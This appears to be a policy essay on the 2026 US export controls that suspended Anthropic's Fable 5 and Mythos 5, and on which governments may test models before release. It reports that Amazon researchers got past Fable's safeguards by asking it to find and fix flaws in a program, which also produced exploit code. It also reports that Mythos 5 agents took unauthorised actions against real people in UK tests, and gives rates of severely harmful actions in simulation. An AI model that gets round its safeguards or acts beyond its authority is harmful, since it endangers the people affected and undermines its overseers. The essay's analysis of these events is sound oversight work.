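Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. The statement does not say which US office took part or how many of the hours were the governments' own. CAISI is the most likely office, since it had an agreement with Anthropic for such tests.

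On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models were also worrying, according to Fortune (2026). Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then held an emergency meeting, according to Digital Today's summary of Politico's reporting.

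Two accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily before issuing an order. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and made no commitment, which Bessent called a "bad decision". David Sacks gave a harsher account, saying that Amodei refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model.

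Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Bloomberg's account of the letter appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

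The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A check at login would not have covered every user, because many businesses build Claude into software that sends it requests automatically, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains.

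### The evidence

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic understood that the method amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix what was wrong with it. A White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that Bessent and Cairncross felt they had "proof".

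On the evening of the order, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It later reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake because it had just filed to go public, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat these tests.

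The government still had a reasonable argument. Fable's filters limit what the public can do with a model that is much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. If a simple request gets past those filters, a cleverer one may draw out hacking abilities that GPT-5.5 doesn't have. An administration official made roughly this distinction in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

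Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had unblocked only requests of that kind. Testers could settle this by trying to extend the technique to dangerous requests.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issues export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's findings do not explain the order very well. Officials had already halted CAISI's public reports, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what CAISI's testers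 thought.

Fear of China may have been a second motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* mentions the danger of distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. The risk is real, but it also applies to other American models and does not explain a ban on access by British hospitals or Canadian banks.

### Is answering a question an export?

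Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

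The letter rested on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, although the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision establishes that using a model over the internet is an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

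The department could reply that distillation uses a model's answers to copy the technology, and Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work out its source code. This seems a good answer, and it leaves the order with a weak legal basis. A Biden rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

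The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler confirmed that they had not reviewed this letter before it was sent. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 26 June the department allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Customers had been able to use Fable for about three of its first 22 days.

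To get there, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers bear part of the cost. Alongside it, the company announced four commitments:

- to give chosen government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working beside the testers;
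- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publishing them;
- to set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing;
- to work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic describes these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had its own reasons to offer some of them, since it has long wanted rules that also bind its competitors. But a company whose best product is off the market is poorly placed to offer less. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that could cover much more than one jailbreak.

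Other companies also faced pressure. OpenAI announced a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 on the day of the partial clearance and said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). An official had already told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

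A week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum meant to stop suppliers from cutting off the military. Section 2(c) of the published memorandum, NSPM-11, covers any AI system that national security staff depend on for their missions. The agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent its use, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

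Read literally, this standard rules out depending on a model that runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier can stop them. A copy installed on government computers can meet the standard, and Anthropic gave undisputed evidence in court that it could not shut down such a copy. The memorandum allows agencies to rely on "contractual clauses or other means", so in practice they may accept a promise from the supplier. Requiring approval for changes also has a drawback, because a company that discovers a jailbreak may have to wait for an official's consent before repairing the filter on a military system.

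The shutdown in June was almost exactly what section 2(c) is supposed to prevent, except that it began with the Commerce Department, and the section guards only against companies and adversaries. The NSA's red teams lost Mythos 5 because they had received it through Anthropic's programme for defenders. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements.

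Under section 3(b), agencies may terminate the contracts of companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to section 2. They can do so "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid it by selling through a partner such as Palantir. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

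Agency heads can waive this rule for up to a year, but must personally report each waiver to the White House in writing. The grounds for a waiver include testing, urgent operations and sharing intelligence about threats. The exception for testing is sensible, since a model can threaten American networks whether or not the Pentagon buys it. CAISI probably needs no exception, because section 3(b) concerns national security systems and the memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department.

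A company could lose its contracts for refusing early access. Section 2(a) of the memorandum calls for the best models to reach national security staff "without delay", but it places that duty on the agencies, so a refusal would be hard to describe as a breach. However, an agency does not need a breach to end a contract for convenience. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct", and its final section gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

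### Who runs CAISI

Testers can give companies some protection against arbitrary pressure if they can report that a model is safer than officials fear. To do that, they need job security, which CAISI's leaders have not had.

In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of the centre. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in March.

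Burns would have been judging former colleagues and their competitors, which was a respectable reason to hesitate over the appointment. Governments usually deal with such conflicts by having officials sell their shares and stay out of certain decisions. Removing someone within days is harder to justify, especially if officials knew about the earlier job when they made the appointment. Most people with recent experience of frontier models got it at the companies CAISI tests, so a ban on former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. A ban that applied only to former employees of an unpopular company would be worse, because eligibility would then depend on political favour.

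Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, after about three months. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too, although a Commerce spokesperson called his departure a resignation when Mitchell reported the news. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then also became acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

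Two former officials told the Associated Press that by then the centre's staff had been asked by officials to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. This remains a risk rather than a known case, but an acting director with another full-time job is badly placed to resist such pressure.

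A draft bill dated 22 June from the House Science Committee Republicans (2026) would require the Commerce Department to appoint a qualified director within three months of the bill becoming law. This would limit vacancies, but it would not stop the White House from removing the director soon after the appointment.

The centre's small budget also makes it depend on the companies. Anthropic's offer of engineers and computing power would let government testers do work they could not otherwise afford. But if they came to rely on it, they could lose that computing power, as well as access to the next model, after writing a harsh report. Congress could cheaply avoid this dependence by paying for the computing power itself.

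### What the government needs from the companies

The government could punish Anthropic while still needing its models. Despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei met Wiles and Bessent on 17 April to discuss the government's use of Mythos Preview, which the NSA already had, according to Mitchell. Both sides called the meeting productive.

Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explain that the government cannot outbuild the leading companies, so it tries to influence them through contracts, research partnerships and the threat of termination. Buying from several suppliers helps with ordinary work, but less so in the first months after one company makes a large advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because there may be no equivalent to buy yet.

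That gave Anthropic some bargaining power in June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The department first restored access to Mythos for network defenders and infrastructure providers, who needed it most. The damage to the government's own defensive work probably helped end the dispute quickly, though nobody has confirmed this.

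Companies also help to write the rules. Anthropic worked with at least four civilian offices and the security agencies on the approach behind EO 14409. It says it did this over the ten weeks before 30 June, so the work began within days of Amodei's meeting with Wiles and Bessent. Officials who regulate a new technology have to consult its makers. The work did not protect Anthropic from an order that bypassed the scheme it had helped to design.

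A less visible piece of rule-writing may matter more. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal would score four things:

1. how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
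4. how easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things, as Anthropic's tests indicate. It might score high on the third and fourth, because asking a model to fix a program takes no special skill. The overall score would therefore depend on how the criteria are weighted, and the companies drafting the scale sell the models being scored. CAISI could reduce this problem by setting the weights itself and testing them on past cases, including this one.

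The administration may let the AI industry supervise itself. Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Under the Force's plan, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). So if a company ignored the standards, the Force would have to rely on persuasion or on other offices' powers.

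NSPM-11 also encourages people to move between government and AI companies. The memorandum calls for special pay to attract technical staff and an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts who would help the government when needed. Crowell & Moring asks whether taking part might become an unspoken condition of doing business with the Pentagon. A company that lent its engineers would gain useful contacts, but it might also be doing so because it was afraid to refuse. Burns's removal shows that experience at a leading company can also count against someone.

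### Capture, coercion or bargaining?

The order of 12 June was coercive. Officials asked for something that Anthropic was free to refuse, and when it did not agree, they took two products off the market under a law that probably did not cover them. The officials may have sincerely feared cyberattacks, but the order would still be coercive. Kessler later extended the threat to other companies when asked whether the government could compel the next one to come forward, answering that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

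It is harder to tell whether officials were also punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme caution about national security. Amazon's warning and the quick settlement are evidence against punishment. If officials had learned of a comparable weakness in a rival's equally capable model and done nothing, that would be strong evidence for it.

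The settlement was closer to ordinary bargaining, since each side had something the other needed, but the terms were unequal because the government could shut down Anthropic's products overnight. The government got a better filter, earlier access and help with its testing. Anthropic got its products back and a larger part in designing the next set of rules.

The case that companies have captured the officials who oversee them is weaker. In June officials acted against a leading company on thin evidence, and captured officials would not have acted even on good evidence. The proposed industry body is a better reason for concern. If its standards only required what the companies already did, and officials then cut back their own tests, the critics would be largely right. The body might do useful work without replacing public oversight if CAISI kept testing independently and could publish its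 disagreements.

Voluntary access explains less of this pressure than its critics suppose. The Commerce Department's power comes from export law and the Pentagon's comes from its budget, and both would have that power even if no company had ever submitted a model for testing. Testing before release did not protect Anthropic from export controls, and the evidence against Fable came from Amazon. Access may have shortened the dispute, because CAISI could compare the new safeguards with the old ones. The dispute's effect on access is clearer, since Anthropic promised the government more access than before after 18 days under export controls.

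## Which governments get to test

AI companies promised Britain early access to their models three years before Washington's settlement with Anthropic, but Britain had far less power to enforce those promises.

### From Bletchley Park to regular testing

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. That November, Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On its second day, leading companies and a group of governments, including the United States, Japan, Canada and the European Union, agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but did not join the testing plan. The plan had no legal force and did not specify how early a government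 would receive a model, or for how long.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to the same month, but companies were slow to hand over unreleased models. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and how the feedback would work. Two months later Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, did not want companies to jump through hoops in every country and regarded the American institute as Meta's main contact.

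Clegg's complaint was partly fair, because if ten institutes each wanted three weeks with a model and a team of engineers to answer questions, a company would spend much of the year on testing. But his complaint also implied that most countries would have to rely on Washington.

The first clear success came in June 2024, when Anthropic gave the British institute the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart under an agreement the two governments had signed that April. Joint tests followed that autumn, and early access then became routine. By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

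The institute's work on Mythos Preview also mattered outside Britain. The AI scientist Yann LeCun had dismissed the alarm over the model as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do much the same. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that governments wanted independent verification, which the institute could provide because it had early access and no product to sell.

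### September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only a set of American organisations could use the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

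That restriction does not fully explain the decision. eWeek points out that the institute was able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations after a government review. Some people suspected a connection with the British tests in July, in which Mythos 5 agents took unauthorised actions against real people. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings.

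A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request went to both companies, so it doesn't look like Anthropic's revenge for an embarrassing test.

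The order of events is still uncertain. Some accounts say Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in response to the request, but Politico did not say when officials made it. British testers were examining OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic left the institute out, so either the request came later or officials had already finished with that model. On 22 September the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

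Officially, the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was not the policy in 2024, when the two institutes jointly tested Claude and o1.

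The British reaction was restrained. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office had already said that the institute continued to "collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. The institute could have lost its remaining access in a public quarrel. In private, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal, and on 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had given way. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British officials may have needed American consent to test models built partly there.

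*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither Trump's representatives nor the two American companies immediately commented on the change. The British government confirmed on 12 October that testing would continue, but did not say the arrangement was permanent.

Cooperation with OpenAI has clearly resumed. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results for the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested with the hacking safeguards switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Ordinary customers cannot get that version, so OpenAI must have helped. The institute did not say whether it had the model before launch, so it is unclear how much of the old arrangement has returned.

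### The American case for going first

Suppose a new model can find flaws in software that runs American power stations. Every extra group of testers could discover those flaws, and a leak from any of them would help an attacker. An American official could reasonably want the flaws repaired before more groups test the model. The National Cyber Security Centre, which receives the results of the British institute's hacking tests, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ breaks into foreign networks as well as defending British ones, so American officials could worry about it as critics worry about the NSA.

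This argument supports a short delay better than a long one. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and runs much of the same software. An attacker who gets into a bank's London office may be able to reach its New York office, so slow repairs in Britain also leave Americans exposed.

Theft is also a real risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. That is a reason to give fewer people access to a model, but it also means thieves may find the company an easier target than the testers. A British tester who sends questions to a company's servers never has the model's weights. American officials could more fairly cite the agents that misbehaved in the institute's July tests, although some of the companies had made similar mistakes.

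Politics may have contributed. According to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was promising to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. An American official who opposed such standards might not want to help Britain collect evidence for them. But Trump's objection fits a world regulator much better than it fits the institute, which is a technical body of one allied government.

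Testing in sequence also takes longer. If American officials use all 30 days before a launch on 1 November, British testers can start only on launch day. To give them the EU code's 20 business days, the company would have to delay the launch until about 29 November, which few companies would volunteer to do. If both governments tested at the same time, the launch date would not have to move.

### What a country without access loses

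Access before release gives a government time to protect its own systems. After the British institute published its December results, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A government with no access can give the same advice only after someone else publishes a result or after an attack.

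Even after a warning, a country's defenders need to use the model to find the flaws in their own networks, but in September only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that security leaders complained in June that such limits put defenders at a disadvantage. Restoring the British institute's access did not by itself give British hospitals or banks access to the model.

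Testing models gives a government its own evidence for making rules. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors. Narayan was preparing amendments to a different bill, to tighten the duty of companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. To assess either proposal, Parliament would have to judge what the newest models can do. Without British tests, it would depend on the companies and on foreign officials, who both have a stake in the answer.

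American officials had stopped CAISI from publishing most of its results in June, and the NSA's benchmark is secret. The British institute was therefore one of the few government bodies still publishing detailed findings about American models when the White House asked companies to delay its access.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek. The company warned that the simulation did not predict behaviour in real use. The testers who had documented Mythos 5's misconduct were well placed to check that improvement but did not get the chance to do so before launch.

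A country without early access can still buy an ordinary subscription on launch day. Claude Fable 5.1, the filtered version of Mythos 5.1, was on general sale, so British testers could study much of the model's behaviour. They would learn what the public could do with it, but much less about what someone who stole the model could do.

### Europe, Japan, Canada and the rest of the network

The European Union has strong legal powers over models on its market, but they work mainly after launch. Companies that have signed its code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The office therefore receives documents at about the time British testers would be finishing their work. A model offered only to American organisations may fall outside the EU's powers, since the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market. A British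 law that required testing before sale in Britain would have the same gap.

Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic that covers evaluation methods. This is a useful start, since an institute needs good tests before it can make use of access to a model, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to providing every new Claude model before release.

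Canada launched its own institute in November 2024. When Mythos appeared in 2026, finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about it. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, thought it serious enough for every finance minister's attention, according to Jones. There is no public sign that Canadian testers had examined the model by then, so Canada may have taken part in the meetings without being able to check how dangerous the model was.

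These three belong to an international network of institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership does not entitle an institute to test unreleased models. For its first joint exercise, the network tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, so nobody had to grant early access. Such exercises help members find out why two institutes get different scores from the same model.

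A government's access to unreleased models depends more on its relationships with a few American companies than on its need. Britain has access because it started early, spent heavily and hired people the companies respected. Kenya would find that hard to copy, although Kenyan banks are no safer than British banks from a new hacking model.

### Four proposed remedies

| Remedy | What the US government would have to do | What the companies would have to do |
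|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Let allied testers start at the same time as its own | Give both the same version and support them together |
| Shared results without shared models | Pass on findings quickly, including some classified ones | Agree that foreign governments may see confidential results |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nothing, unless it signs | Arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents |
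| UN framework | Negotiate common rules and accept independent oversight | Open some of their testing to a body they did not choose |

Joint testing has the best record. The American and British institutes jointly tested two models in 2024 and China's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Joint testing addresses Clegg's complaint, because the company deals with one group of testers at a time, and it avoids the delays of sequential testing. American agencies could keep their classified tests separate. The White House would have to give up its wish to test first, though it could ask British testers to stay away from American government software until the repairs were finished. For countries without skilled testers, joint testing offers little beyond training.

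Shared results would suit more countries. The model stays where it is, so there is no new copy to steal, and a small state would get a warning without paying for its own institute. Britain shared results with the Americans in June 2024. But a country that receives only conclusions cannot tell whether the tests were any good. It would help if the receiving country supplied some of the questions. Japan, for example, could send 50 tasks in Japanese, and CAISI could run them and return the model's complete answers. Japan would still have to trust CAISI to run them properly, but it would no longer depend on American judgement about what to ask.

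The Paris Call would not have prevented the events of September. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could keep its promise by hiring a private auditor in California, or could decide that foreign testing was not "appropriate" because the White House had objected. The call would be much stronger if the signatories named the public institutes that should receive a model, set a minimum number of days, and agreed to announce when a government had asked them to withhold one. A company could announce such a request without American permission, unless the request was classified.

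The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further on 23 November, calling for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Only this one of the four remedies would give countries such as Kenya a voice in the rules. It is also the hardest for Washington to accept, given Trump's view of "globalist" bodies and his preference for letting developers police themselves. The argument about leaks is strongest here, because a UN body answers to China and Russia as well as to American allies.

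A UN body could avoid part of that problem by never receiving a model. It could check whether a competent national institute had tested each one, for how long and with what access, and publish the answers. The US government would have to disclose that a test took place but not the results. Companies would have to confirm which version they had supplied. Other countries would get no early warning about a particular model, but they would know whether anyone outside the company had examined it.
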